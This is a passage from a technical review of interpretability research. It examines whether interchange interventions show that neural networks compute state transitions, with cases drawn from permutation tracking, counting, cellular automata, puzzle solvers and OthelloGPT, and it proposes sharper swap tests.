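| base, ordinary run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| after the swap, if the network updates a stored state | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| after the swap, if the network recounts at every position | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Right after the swap, both networks output the source's answer, which shows only that the unit stores the state. The output one symbol later tests whether the network computes the transition from that state. The updating network applies the base's third symbol to the source's state, whereas the recounting network recounts the base's symbols and outputs 0, as it would without the swap.

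### Permutations with written-out steps

Many of the experiments use permutations, which rearrange a row of objects. The state after several permutations is the single permutation that has the same effect as applying them all in order. The set A5 contains the 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps of two objects can produce.

In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 to follow chains of these permutations. The input lists the permutations, and the model then writes, in order, the state after each one. The window at each step holds two values, the last state written and the next permutation in the list, so the table has 60 × 60 = 3,600 rows.

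To find the parts responsible, Zhang and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head or one MLP layer with its output on another prompt that leads to a different next state. An MLP layer is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The largest effects came from the first MLP layer at the position of the current permutation and the last few MLP layers at the position where the model writes its answer. This pattern hardly changed from step to step. They conclude that the MLP layers mainly implement the state transition.

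The swaps support a weaker conclusion than that. The reason is easier to see in models the researchers also trained on addition modulo 60. Suppose the base has state 20 and symbol 5, so its next state is 25, and the source has state 40 and symbol 7, so its next state is 47.

| copied from the source | predicted answer |
|---|---|
| only the state | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| only the symbol | 20 + 7 = 27 |
| the finished next state | 47 |

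If swapping a late MLP layer gives 47, that layer carries the finished next state, but an earlier layer could have done the addition. To test whether the late layer does the addition, an experimenter would replace only the information about the symbol and look for 27.

Swapping the first MLP layer comes close to this test because that layer mostly encodes the current permutation. But the score uses only the probabilities of the base and source answers. If the model gave 27, as the rule predicts, the score would reflect the lost probability of 25 but would not show that the output matched the rule.

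The score also makes it hard to tell whether the model's answer changed. It averages two ratios: the rise in the source answer's probability divided by its old probability, and the fall in the base answer's probability divided by its new probability. Suppose a swap raises the source's answer from 0.01% to 1% and lowers the base's answer from 99% to 50%. The ratios are 99 and 0.98, so the score is about 50, even though the model still gives the base's answer a much higher probability. Researchers can use the score to rank components, but they still need to count correct predictions.

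Swapping single attention heads had little effect, but the model must use attention to move the current permutation from another position to the one where it writes the answer. When the researchers blocked attention between these two positions, the accuracy of a probe for the permutation at the answer position fell from over 90% to almost zero. Several heads probably carry the same information, in which case swapping one at a time would understate their importance, as with the duplicate units for Rule 30.

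The paper's other evidence comes from individual neurons. For each of the 3,600 combinations of state and permutation, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by how strongly its output favours the correct next state. They then compared the 60 combinations with the highest products to the 60 that lead to a particular next state. In the last MLP layer, the two sets overlapped on at least 12 combinations for some next state in 90.0% of neurons, where chance would give about one, and on all 60 in about 15.5%.

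However, the multiplication builds part of the result into the test, at least as the paper's pseudocode describes it. A neuron with the same positive activation on every combination would have its highest products on exactly the 60 combinations that lead to the state it promotes most. It would count as a perfect match, although its activation carries no information about the state. A separate comparison of which neurons are active avoids this problem. Prompts activated nearly the same neurons when they shared a next state and nearly separate sets when they did not. This is reasonable evidence that the late layers represent the next state, though the comparison involves no swap.

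Editing the written states shows the transition more directly. When an earlier state in the chain was wrong but the last one was correct, the model's predictions stayed almost perfect, as expected if the window contains only the last state. When the last state was wrong, accuracy fell to 0.017, which the paper treats as a failure to cope with noise.

But the local rule requires the model to apply the next permutation to its current state, even if that state is false. The same permutation never takes a false state and the true state to the same result, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would also score about zero. The useful measure would be how often the answer equalled the result of applying the next permutation to the false state. The 0.017 can't replace that measure, because random guessing among 60 states would score the same.

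After training on chains with such errors, the model reached 0.896. It seems to do this by retrieving the correct state from its activations at the position where it computed that state. Blocking the last layer's attention to that position left a probe almost unable to find the correct next state. Training data can therefore determine whether a network relies on the state in the written text or on a copy in its activations, so an experimenter who edits or swaps only one of them may get a misleading result.

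### Patterns across layers and positions

A transformer that doesn't write out its steps has to compute the state internally, but not necessarily one step at a time. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to give the state at every position in sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. They predicted what swapping activations at each layer and position would do under several possible algorithms.

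The researchers use pairs of sequences that differ only in the first permutation. They run the network on one sequence, the base, and copy in vectors from the other, the source, at a single layer for every position from the start up to a chosen point. They then measure how far the final answer moves from the base's towards the source's. This shows how far along the sequence the effect of the first permutation has travelled by that layer.

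For a chain of eight permutations, a sequential algorithm combines one more permutation with the running state in each layer. An associative algorithm merges neighbouring groups. In layer 1, each position combines its own permutation with the one before it. In layer 2, it combines this result with the one from two positions back, so the result covers four permutations, and after layer 3 it covers eight. A parallel algorithm combines all the permutations within a fixed number of layers. The table gives the number of positions, counted from the start, that a swap has to cover to restore the source's answer at the eighth position.

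| vectors copied after | sequential | associative | parallel, with all the combining in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| layer 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| layer 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| layer 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The trained models fell into two groups, and models that differed only in the order of their training examples sometimes ended up in different groups. One group showed the associative pattern, in which the required length grows exponentially with depth, and the other showed a mixture. Neither the sequential nor the purely parallel pattern appeared. The sequential algorithm could not have solved the full task, because a 12-layer model would run out of layers long before the hundredth permutation.

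Li and colleagues propose that the mixed pattern arises because the network computes one part of the state, its parity, early. A permutation is even or odd depending on the number of two-object swaps needed to produce it, and the parity of a chain of permutations is the XOR of their parities. The network could compute parity in a few early layers and find the rest of the state by merging groups.

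This hypothesis makes a more specific prediction when the base and source have final states of opposite parity. If the swap comes after the layers that compute parity and leaves out the last position, that position has already computed the base's parity, so the swap can supply only the rest of the source's state. The answer should have the wrong parity, and Li and colleagues found that it did. When the final states had the same parity, the mixed models showed the ordinary associative pattern.

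The wrong-parity answers are the most persuasive part of the study. In many pairs, combining the base's parity with the rest of the source's state predicts an answer that is correct for neither sequence, as in a crossed pair for Rule 30. There is no reason to expect a general disturbance to get only the parity wrong. The exponential patterns are less specific, because the two sequences are identical after the first permutation and a fully successful swap restores the source's answer. They show the route the information takes but not the function that combines it with the later permutations. The paper calls the patterns necessary but not sufficient for the corresponding algorithms.

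A harder test would use sequences that also differ later on. Under the associative algorithm, the vector at position 4 after layer 2 in the eight-permutation example holds the combined effect of the first four permutations. If the experimenter copies only that vector, the answer at position 8 should be the combined effect of the source's first four permutations followed by the base's last four. The answers at positions 5, 6 and 7 should stay the same, because layer 3 computes them from other vectors. A network that updated a single running state would change its answers at positions 5 through 8.

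If the associative account is right, the network combines permutations in groups of increasing length and stores the effect of each group, independent of the starting state. Its outputs match the machine's at every position, but the hypothesis that it computes them with the machine's transition would be wrong, because no internal step takes the current state and one symbol and returns the next state.

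### Counting up and down

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a task with a simpler transition. The network reads between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens and a trigger token, and must then produce the same number of response tokens and stop. Under the main hypothesis, the network tracks a count and a phase. The count goes up by 1 with each demonstration token and down by 1 with each response token, and the phase determines whether it goes up or down. The network should stop when the count reaches 0 in the response phase.

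The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, which carry a hidden vector from one symbol to the next. The researchers used DAS to find the part of this vector that holds the count. They copied that part from a random step in one sequence to a random step in another, the base, and let the network continue from there.

Suppose the base has seven demonstrations and the swap comes after the fifth, when the count is 5. The source has already produced four of its six responses, so its count is 2. After the swap, the two remaining demonstrations should raise the count from 2 to 4, and the network should then produce four responses. Without the swap, the base would produce seven responses and the source two more. The network reaches the predicted answer only if it adds to and subtracts from the new count and keeps the base's phase.

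This is evidence for a transition as well as for a stored count, and the scoring makes it fairly strong. A swap counts as correct only if every later response token and the stop token are right. If the moments are chosen at random as the paper describes, base and source should have the same count in only about 8% of pairs, so a swap with no effect would score about 8%. A real effect is therefore much easier to detect than in Rule 30, where a unit with no effect scores 62.5%.

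When demonstrations and responses used different tokens, the count and phase scored higher than the variables of an alternative program that counts demonstrations and responses separately. Choosing neurons by eye worked much worse. In one LSTM with 20 dimensions, the activations of two neurons closely followed the count, but copying both produced the predicted behaviour only 39.9% of the time. The errors showed no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one.

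Swaps also became less accurate as the counts grew and as the difference between base and source increased. Grant and colleagues therefore describe the counts as graded variables rather than fully discrete ones, and suggest that the networks' greater experience with small numbers may contribute. The strict scoring could also contribute, because a larger count requires more correct tokens in a row. Recording how far each wrong answer was from the predicted number would help separate these explanations. An off-by-one error on a count of 18 would suggest an imprecise copy, whereas a response of random length would suggest that the swap had broken the computation.

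A small change to the task, using the same token for demonstrations and responses, made the result much less clear. Rotations then gave relatively low scores for both programs in the GRUs. A more flexible linear map, whose directions need not be at right angles, gave over 95% both for the count and phase and for the rival program's two separate counts. The researchers point out that the single count is the difference between the other two. They conclude only that an experimenter can recover and control count and phase variables through a linear map, not that these networks have distinct ones of the kind found in the original task. That seems right, since the scores no longer distinguish the two programs. The flexible map didn't fit every program equally well, as another reached only 89.4% on the same networks.

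Task accuracy and the score for the count began to rise at about the same point in training and levelled off together. At least for GRUs on the original task, the curves give no sign that the networks first learned separate responses to different inputs and only later combined them into one count. A much later rise in the score than in accuracy could have suggested that they did.

### Swapping the whole hidden state

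Grant and colleagues also tested whether a single hidden vector holds everything that later steps need. They call a state with this property Markovian. The test replaces the entire vector at the current position in one sequence, the base, with a vector from another, the source. If the later outputs follow the source, the vector held all the relevant information. If they still follow the base, the network gets its information from elsewhere.

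For a recurrent network with a single hidden vector, this swap would prove almost nothing. The vector is the network's only link to the symbols it has already read. Replacing all of it makes the run continue exactly as though the source's earlier symbols had come before the base's remaining ones. The outputs therefore have to be as accurate as the network is on that combined sequence, whatever the vector represents. (In an LSTM, the memory passed along consists of two vectors, so an experimenter has to replace both.)

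A transformer can attend to earlier positions, so the outcome of an interchange intervention on one is not fixed in advance. Grant and colleagues used two-layer models and replaced the vector after layer 1, the last point from which it can affect later positions. They conclude that these models recompute what they need from the input tokens at each step. In effect, such a transformer assigns +1 to every demonstration and −1 to every response, and stops when the sum is 0. Some models that received position information partly relied on it instead of a count. They did not do so when trained on sequences with blank tokens, which broke the link between position and number.

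The paper also proves that transformers without enough attention layers must work this way. A position can read earlier positions only from the layer below, so if each position had to take the finished count from the one before it and add 1, every step would require another layer. Two layers would be far too few for 20 tokens. The result applies to models that are shallow relative to the length of the task, so it doesn't rule out that a deep transformer passes a state along.

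### Tracking two objects out of five

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) used permutation tasks to test for both a stored state and a transition. Recurrent networks trained on A5, without written-out steps, went through a stage when they gave the right state about a third of the time. During this stage, they were tracking the locations of two of the five objects. Two objects can occupy 20 ordered pairs of locations, and each pair is compatible with three of the 60 states, so a network that tracks the pair and picks among the three states at random should be right a third of the time.

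The partial state has its own local rule. If a tracked object is at location 2 and the next permutation moves whatever is at location 2 to location 5, the object is now at location 5, wherever the untracked objects are. The window is the pair of locations and the next permutation, so the table has 20 × 60 = 1,200 rows.

To find where the networks store the pair, Zhang and Li averaged the hidden vectors for each of the 20 pairs and looked for the directions in which the averages differ. Unlike DAS, this method doesn't adjust the directions to make the swaps succeed, so it is less likely to find a direction that works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Three directions were enough to distinguish the 20 averages in four of the six networks, and the other two needed seven.

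They then swapped these directions between sequences halfway through 100 permutations, using 2,000 pairs of sequences in which the tracked objects were at different locations. The network then continued with the rest of the base's permutations. The prediction at every step was the source's pair of locations, moved by the base's permutations since the swap.

The outputs matched this prediction 90.0–99.9% of the time across six networks tested at three points in training. Replacing the layer's whole activation did at most 2.5 percentage points better. When the researchers swapped everything in the layer except the chosen directions, the outputs followed the base's own pair 89.1–99.9% of the time. Much of the shortfall came from errors the networks make even without a swap, since the network with the lowest result, 90.0%, was right about the pair only 93.2% of the time when nothing was swapped.

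This is good evidence for a transition. The network had not yet read the 50 later permutations at the time of the swap, so the layer couldn't have held the answers in advance. The other layer kept its base activations, so replacing one layer did not replace the whole past. In one LSTM and one GRU, the researchers also replaced the layer with noise of the same size or with its own values in shuffled order. The outputs then matched the source only 4–6.5% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance with 20 pairs.

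In the two networks with seven directions, the directions separate into a group of three and a group of four, so a swap can cover only part of the state. In the middle of the partial-tracking stage, swapping the group of three gave a match of 16–17%, swapping the group of four gave about 21%, and swapping both gave over 99%. The group of four roughly encodes the location of one tracked object, but swapping either group alone does not install the pair.

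The paper also proposes that the networks carry out the transition by rotation. In the networks with three directions, the 20 averages lie almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron, and each input permutation moves them approximately as a rotation would. The fitted rotations had a relative squared error of at most 0.23% for the averages of all six networks and 1.6–8.5% for individual hidden vectors. The swaps confirm that the chosen directions carry the pair and that the network updates it, but they don't test whether the network updates it by rotation. An experimenter could test this by rotating the chosen part of a vector without supplying the next permutation and checking whether the network then behaves as though it had read that permutation.

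The transformers in the same study gave a very different result. Most of them also tracked only a part of the state that doesn't depend on the order of the permutations. For rearrangements of four objects, this part is the parity, which a network can find by counting the odd permutations.

Zhang and Li examined 40 trained transformers on 11 tasks, some saved at different points in training from the same starting weights. They swapped the directions that distinguish the partial states at position 51, just before the network produces its output. In 39 of the 40, the network got the partial state right at least 95% of the time, and in these the swap changed the output to the source's partial state in 93–100% of pairs. Swapping the same number of random directions did this in at most 0.33% of pairs. Because the swap comes after the last layer, it can't affect any later position, so it tests only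 the stored value.

They therefore also replaced the whole vector one layer earlier, where it can still affect later positions. If the network carried the partial state forward, every later answer would change accordingly. The table gives the median agreement over the 40 transformers.

| position | agrees with the source's state carried forward | agrees with the base's usual state |
|---|---|---|
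| 52 | 0.9% | 96.8% |
| 56 | 0.06% | 99.6% |
| 71 | 0.05% | 99.8% |

The transformers behaved like the recounting network in the parity example, but Zhang and Li give two reasons to interpret this result cautiously. Even at position 51, the earlier replacement changed the answer in as few as 28.6% of pairs in some models, so it didn't always install the source's state. The information might also be spread over several positions, so replacing one would not be enough.

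The choice of later positions could matter too. In the ideal associative algorithm, the fourth layer reads the result from eight positions back, so a change at position 51 would first show up at position 59. It would not show up at any of the three positions in the table. These transformers probably don't use that algorithm, since the part of the state they track doesn't depend on order, but reporting every later position would show whether the choice matters.

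### Testing one transition at a time

The next table compares the studies according to what a successful swap could establish about the rule.

| experiment | what the swap copies | transition or stored state? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, written-out steps | a late MLP layer | stored: the layer carries the next state |
| Li and colleagues, layer patterns | all positions up to a chosen one | mostly the route of the information, with some evidence of how two parts of the state combine |
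| Grant and colleagues, recurrent networks | the count | transition: many steps from the new count, scored together |
| Grant and colleagues, transformers | one whole vector | neither directly: whether later steps depend on that vector |
| Zhang and Li, recurrent networks | the locations of two objects | transition: 50 steps from the new pair, averaged |
| Zhang and Li, transformers | the partial state at one position | stored: the current answer changes, but later answers usually don't |

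Even the two experiments with good evidence for a transition don't report results separately for each row of the rule's table. Over many steps, an error in one row can change the average a lot or not at all, depending on the rule.

When the updates are permutations, a network that makes one mistake and then follows the rule stays wrong, because applying the same permutation to two different pairs of locations always leaves them different. If a network always failed on one of the 1,200 rows, that row would come up once in 1,200 steps on average, and agreement over the next 50 steps would drop by about 2 percentage points. An agreement of 99.9% therefore rules out such a failure, while 95% leaves it possible, though the network's ordinary errors may explain the whole shortfall.

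In a parity task, a network can give the right final answer even if it stops updating its state after a swap. Suppose the swap sets the state to 0 and the next two symbols are both 1. The correct outputs are 1 and then 0. This network would output 0 both times, so its final answer would still be right. He et al. score only the final parity in their experiment with recurrent networks, so they can't detect this failure when an even number of 1s follows the swap. Scoring the output after every symbol would detect it.

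In other machines, a later symbol can erase the effect of the swap. For example, a machine that reports whether it has read any 1 so far follows the rule next state = state OR symbol. Once it reads a 1 among the base's remaining symbols, its state is 1 whatever the swap did, and all later outputs match the prediction automatically. Adding more steps after that would only raise the score, so the useful outputs are those between the swap and that 1.

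The simplest way to avoid these complications is to read the output one symbol after the swap and list the results by source state and base symbol. A parity machine needs four entries, each tested with many earlier sequences. The base's state should differ from the source's so that a swap with no effect counts as a failure. For the rule that moves two objects, Zhang and Li's experiment already produces 100,000 predictions for each network at each point in training, or about 83 for each of the 1,200 rows. Sorting these predictions by row, and counting only steps that follow a correct prediction, would give a success rate for each transition without any new swaps.

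## Experiments on networks that predict cellular automata and board positions

Networks that predict cellular automata or board positions should be the easiest to test with interchange interventions, because the rule determines which cells matter, and an experimenter can set up any window and work out what a swap should do. Yet most of the published evidence about these networks comes from probes, deletions and attention weights, and the interventions that researchers did run leave open whether a component computes a step of the rule. The tests described below as proposals would help to settle this, and the researchers concerned do not report running them.

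### A row missing from the training data

Gray trained two-layer transformers on Rule 150 (L XOR C XOR R) without ever giving them the correct output for one of the eight windows. The network's predictions for that window did not count in training. But the network had to predict four steps in a row, using its output from each step as the input to the next, so a wrong prediction for the missing window caused errors in later steps, at cells that did count.

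After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing output, and in all 8 the missing window was 010 or 101. Gray then trained for 220 passes with each of the other six windows missing, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded, where success means at least 70% accuracy on the missing window. Copying from similar windows would have given the wrong output, but the result doesn't show how the network computes the right one. It could XOR the cells in any of several orders, or it could have a separate neuron for each window, with later errors indirectly training the neuron for the missing window.

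Gray examined two networks that reached 100% on the missing window. Setting the first layer's output to zero cut accuracy to 20.5% in one and 13.1% in the other, and doing the same to the second layer cut it to 0% in both. These figures probably refer to the missing window alone, since a network that always gave the same answer would be right on half of the eight windows. Both networks therefore need both layers, but a lookup network would too.

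Gray also fitted a polynomial to the networks' outputs, with terms for L, C, R and all their products. XOR of three cells can be written as L + C + R − 2LC − 2LR − 2CR + 4LCR, and the fitted product terms, which range from −25.3 to 46.1, have roughly these proportions. However, such a polynomial has eight coefficients, which is enough to reproduce any eight outputs exactly, so the perfect fit was guaranteed and the coefficients only restate the outputs. Gray accepts this limit and claims that the networks compute XOR, not that they use a particular circuit to do so.

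His appendix does contain a swap. He flipped neighbouring cells in the input, which reduced accuracy to about 6%, and then copied activations from the original run into the altered one. This restored at least 98.6% of the accuracy at every point he tried, including the embedding, the set of vectors that encodes the input before any layer runs. Copying the embeddings of all the cells restores the original input, so accuracy had to recover. Copying whole later layers has the same effect, as an earlier section explained. The experiment therefore can't show where the network computes any step of the rule.

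The probe results are more useful for designing a better swap. After the first layer, a probe at the centre cell's position predicted C with 100% accuracy, but L and R with only 75.4% and 75.3%. If the first layer supplied only the sum L + R, a probe for L would be right whenever the sum was 0 or 2 and half the time when it was 1, or 75% overall. So the first layer may add the two neighbours without keeping their separate values. The sum is enough to compute XOR, since the output is 1 exactly when C + (L + R) is odd.

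This suggests a proposed test. The unit would be what the first layer's attention heads add to the vector at the centre cell. With 000 as the base, the possible contents of the unit lead to these outputs:

| the unit carries | source 100 | source 001 | source 101 | source 010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L + R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the whole window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| nothing that the network uses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

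If the intervention failed, the experimenter would need to check whether the second layer's attention heads fetch the neighbours again. If they did, the experimenter would have to swap what both layers fetch.

### Recovering a row of Rule 30

Gray ran the same experiment on Rule 30, with ten runs for each missing window.

| missing window | C OR R | successful runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 |
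| 001 | 1 | 5 |
| 010 | 1 | 6 |
| 011 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 10 |
| 111 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 20 runs that withheld one of the two windows with m = 0, one succeeded, compared with 40 of the 60 runs that withheld one of the other six. Gray attributes the differences between windows to how strongly the seven visible ones constrain the missing one. More specifically, a network could learn m correctly and then combine it with L in the wrong way. If 000 is missing, NOT (L AND m) gives the right output for the other seven windows, and if 100 is missing, m AND NOT L does. Both formulas still use C OR R and only replace the XOR with a simpler operation.

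Swaps could test whether a network trained without the window 000 has learned Rule 30 or another formula that fits the other seven windows. Suppose one of its units seems to carry m, the OR of the center and right cells. The proposed test runs the network on the base window 001 but gives that unit the value it takes on the source window 100. The network saw the correct outputs for both windows in training. After the swap, L and m are both 0, so Rule 30 predicts 0 XOR 0 = 0, whereas the formula NOT (L AND m) gives 1. Over all 64 pairs of base and source windows, a network using that formula would fail only on the eight where the base's L and the source's m are both 0. That pattern would place the fault in the second step, which combines L and m.

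The successful runs also need the test, because a lookup network would get the missing row right without computing C OR R. Gray proves that a single transformer layer can compute any rule with a three-cell window by constructing such a network, in which two attention heads fetch the neighbours and then eight neurons each respond to one window. If a network passes all 64 swaps for m, and the unit has passed the checks described earlier for learned directions, then the network very probably computes the missing row by the same steps as the others.

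### Finding the rule in earlier rows

In Gray's experiments, the rule is fixed, and training stores it in the weights. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers to continue automata whose rule changes from one input to the next. Each input lists the automaton's history cell by cell. In the simplest version, the network receives four rows of 16 binary cells and predicts the next six rows. The networks predicted at least 99.99% of cells correctly on 25 rules not used in training. They also did well on two-dimensional grids and on probabilistic rules.

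The paper proposes that the first layer gathers the window of the cell to be predicted, and the second layer searches for earlier places with the same window and copies what followed. If this is right, the network can continue Rule 30 without computing C OR R. It would work like a lookup table whose entries come from the input, so the values worth swapping are the window and the recorded outcomes.

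Attention weights and probe results are consistent with the proposal. In both layers, much of the attention went to the cells the proposal predicts. Probes could decode the window after the first layer and the probabilities of the next value after the second. Kazemian and colleagues also set the attention to the predicted cells to zero and rescaled the rest. Accuracy fell, while blocking the same number of random cells had little effect. For the first layer, this deletion is weak evidence, because any method of predicting the next cell needs its window. The second-layer result is more specific, since it shows that the prediction depends on the earlier places where the same window occurred.

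A proposed test of the first step would use two histories with different rules. It would intervene on the vector after the first layer, at the position from which the network makes its prediction.

| | rule behind the history | window | output |
|---|---|---|---|
| base, ordinary run | Rule 30 | 001 | 1 |
| source, ordinary run | Rule 110 | 110 | 1 |
| base after the swap, predicted | Rule 30 | 110 | 0 |

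This pair is crossed because both ordinary outputs are 1 and the predicted output is 0. The base history has to contain the window 110 somewhere for the second layer to locate. The source should come from the same position in its own history, because the vector also encodes position.

For the second step, the rules with random outputs allow a numerical prediction. If a window occurred n times and a 1 followed k times, the best estimate of the probability of a 1 is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For a window that occurred eight times and was followed by a 1 five times, the estimate is 6/10. The experimenter could then take one of the three places where a 0 followed and replace its first-layer vector with one from a history that has the same neighbouring cells in the row before but a 1 as the outcome. The network's probability of a 1 should rise to 7/10. Its ordinary predictions are close enough to the best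 estimate that a change of this size would be easy to detect.

### Counting live cells in the Game of Life

In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, Guo and Liu (2026) tested several kinds of network on the Game of Life and related rules, in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and its number of live neighbours. One two-layer transformer with about 166,000 weights continued the Game of Life without error on an 8 × 8 grid, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it counts neighbours.

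An attention head gives a transformer a simple way to count live cells. The head outputs a weighted average, so with equal weights on a 3 × 3 block it outputs the number of live cells in the block divided by nine. The rule is easy to state using the number of live cells in the block, including the centre cell. If the number is 3, the next value is live. If it is 4, the cell keeps its current value. Otherwise the next value is dead.

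A network could therefore use either the total or the count of the eight neighbours as its intermediate value, as long as the centre cell's own state reaches the later layers separately. A proposed test would swap the output of the head and use pairs for which the two hypotheses disagree:

| base | source | after the swap, if the unit carries the neighbour count | after the swap, if it carries the total |
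|---|---|---|---|
| dead, 5 live neighbours | live, 2 live neighbours | dead | live |
| dead, 5 live neighbours | live, 3 live neighbours | live | dead |
| live, 5 live neighbours | dead, 4 live neighbours | dead | live |

In the last row, both ordinary outputs are dead, so a live cell after the swap would be good evidence for the total. As with the neighbour count, the outputs can't show that the unit stores the exact number, because totals other than 3 and 4 all have the same effect.

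### How far an effect spreads

A local rule also limits which cells can affect one another in a single step. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, measured something close to this in HRM and TRM, two small networks that solve mazes and Sudoku puzzles. Both networks keep a high-level and a low-level vector for every cell and update them many times.

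The researchers added random noise to one cell's vector and recorded how much the vectors at all cells changed. Their score is the share of the total change within a chosen neighbourhood. For mazes, the neighbourhood is the cell and those one step away along the path, and for Sudoku it is the cell's 3 × 3 box. The table gives the results for noise added to the high-level vectors, with the change also measured in those vectors.

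| | expected by chance | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze | 2.6% | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Sudoku | 11.1% | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The effects are clearly more local than chance, though in the low-level vectors of TRM on mazes the share was only 3.2%. But a higher score isn't necessarily better evidence of a rule. The neighbourhood includes the cell itself, so a network whose cells never influenced each other would score 100%. In Sudoku, a digit restricts the 20 other cells in its row, column and box. If a change affected the cell and these 20 equally, only 9/21, or 43%, of the total effect would fall inside the box. The score can suggest how wide the window is, but it can't show whether the effect on a neighbour is correct, because the change is random noise and Sudoku's rules don't define a correct response to it.

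An interchange intervention would make the change to the network's vectors correspond to a change of digit. Suppose the network has filled in cell A with a 5, and a neighbouring empty cell B must be 7 because A and B's other neighbours already use every other digit. The proposed source is a different puzzle in which A is 7 and B is 2. After the experimenter copies A's vectors from the source into the base, only 5 is still possible for B, and neither ordinary run gives that answer. Cells that don't share a row, column or box with A should not change at the next update.

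The experimenter should read the output soon after the swap, because the networks receive the original puzzle again at every update and may recompute A's digit, undoing the change. If B briefly becomes 5 and then returns to 7, that would still support the claim that the network applied the rule to the swapped value.

Miyanishi and Morimura also found that attention was a poor guide to influence in one module of a model of indoor 3D scenes. Attention in all four of the module's layers favoured nearby objects more than chance would predict, but when they restored activations inside the module, the effects were no more concentrated on nearby objects than chance would predict. Attention maps like those for the automaton networks therefore need to be checked with an intervention.

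### Rules for single neurons in Othello

The rule for legal moves in the board game Othello is less tidy than a cellular automaton's, but it still depends on known squares. A player may place a disc on an empty square if, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the player's own. The rule is therefore a large OR, with a pattern of discs as each input.

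OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million weights that learned from lists of random games to predict legal moves, and its predictions are legal more than 99% of the time. Earlier researchers found that probes could read the state of each square from its activations and that some neurons respond to particular patterns. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons by fitting a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from a chain of at most four yes/no questions about the squares and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%).

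They then tested the trees with two kinds of intervention. In the first, they replaced the activations of the well-explained neurons with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the neurons or fixing them at their average activations sharply reduced its accuracy. So the part of the activation the trees don't explain matters little for predicting legal moves. But each tree made its prediction from the same board position the network was processing, so the replacement was usually close to the original value. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the pattern a neuron supposedly detects is absent.

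In the second intervention, the researchers chose two patterns for each of the 60 playable squares that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They set the neurons for the first pattern to zero in positions where only that pattern was present and, as a control, in positions where only the second was present. The table shows the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, where the method worked best.

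| | pattern of the deleted neurons | other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| average fall in the square's probability | 6.2 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.8% |

According to the abstract, the effect was about five to ten times stronger for the right pattern. That fits the last two rows, but the average fall was only twice as large. In about two thirds of positions, the square also kept more than a tenth of its original probability after the deletion. Singh and colleagues conclude that the neurons do what their trees describe and that the network has other mechanisms for the same job. The second claim seems at least as well supported as the first.

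A proposed interchange test would copy the activations of the "diagonal" neurons for one square, say H3, from the network's run on one board position into its run on another. H3 is empty in both positions.

| H3 in the base | H3 in the source | predicted after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| legal by the diagonal only | legal by the row only | illegal |
| illegal | legal by the diagonal only | legal |
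| legal by the row only | legal by the diagonal only | legal |
| legal by both | illegal | legal |

The first pair is the most informative. H3 is legal in both positions, yet the swap should make it illegal, because it removes the diagonal pattern without adding the row pattern. If the neurons only encoded "H3 is legal", the swap would leave it legal. The second pair tests whether the neurons are enough to make a square legal, which no deletion can test. OthelloGPT gives all legal moves about the same probability, so if the base position has ten legal moves, each should fall from 10% to about 9%, and H3 should rise from about 0% to 9%.

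### Many partial rules in place of one

The Othello results fit an account in which the network uses a large collection of partial rules, each tied to a few squares, rather than a single procedure for the rule. The combined effect of these partial rules is usually right. People who study OthelloGPT call this a bag of heuristics. Singh and colleagues quote an example from earlier research, a neuron in an early layer. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The condition doesn't depend on whose discs are on B4 and C4, so the neuron must sometimes be wrong, and other neurons then have to outweigh it.

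Partial rules can also imitate a simple local rule perfectly. Consider a network for Rule 30 with three detectors:

- The first is active when L is 0 and C is 1.
- The second is active when L is 0 and R is 1.
- The third is active on 100 only.

The output is 1 if any detector is active. This gives the right answer for all eight windows, although no single detector computes C OR R or the whole rule. When L = 0, the first two detectors together do compute C OR R, so someone who looked only at those windows could easily conclude that they always do.

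The full set of 64 swaps rules this out. The unit can be any one or more of the three detectors, and none of the seven possible choices passes. The third detector alone does best, with the output matching the prediction in 47 swaps, compared with 40 for a unit that has no effect. One pair of windows is enough to reject all seven choices. With 101 as the base and 000 as the source, the rule predicts 1 XOR 0 = 1. But all three detectors are inactive on both windows, so swapping any of them leaves the output at 0.

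In a trained network the experimenter wouldn't know the detectors in advance, so it would help to compare sources that have the same m for different reasons. In the example, 010 and 001 both have m = 1, but 010 activates the first detector and 001 the second. If the unit is the first detector and the base is 000, the swap gives 1 with the source 010 and 0 with the source 001. A unit that carried m would give 1 both times. The same idea applies to the Othello pairs with a diagonal in one position and a row in the other.

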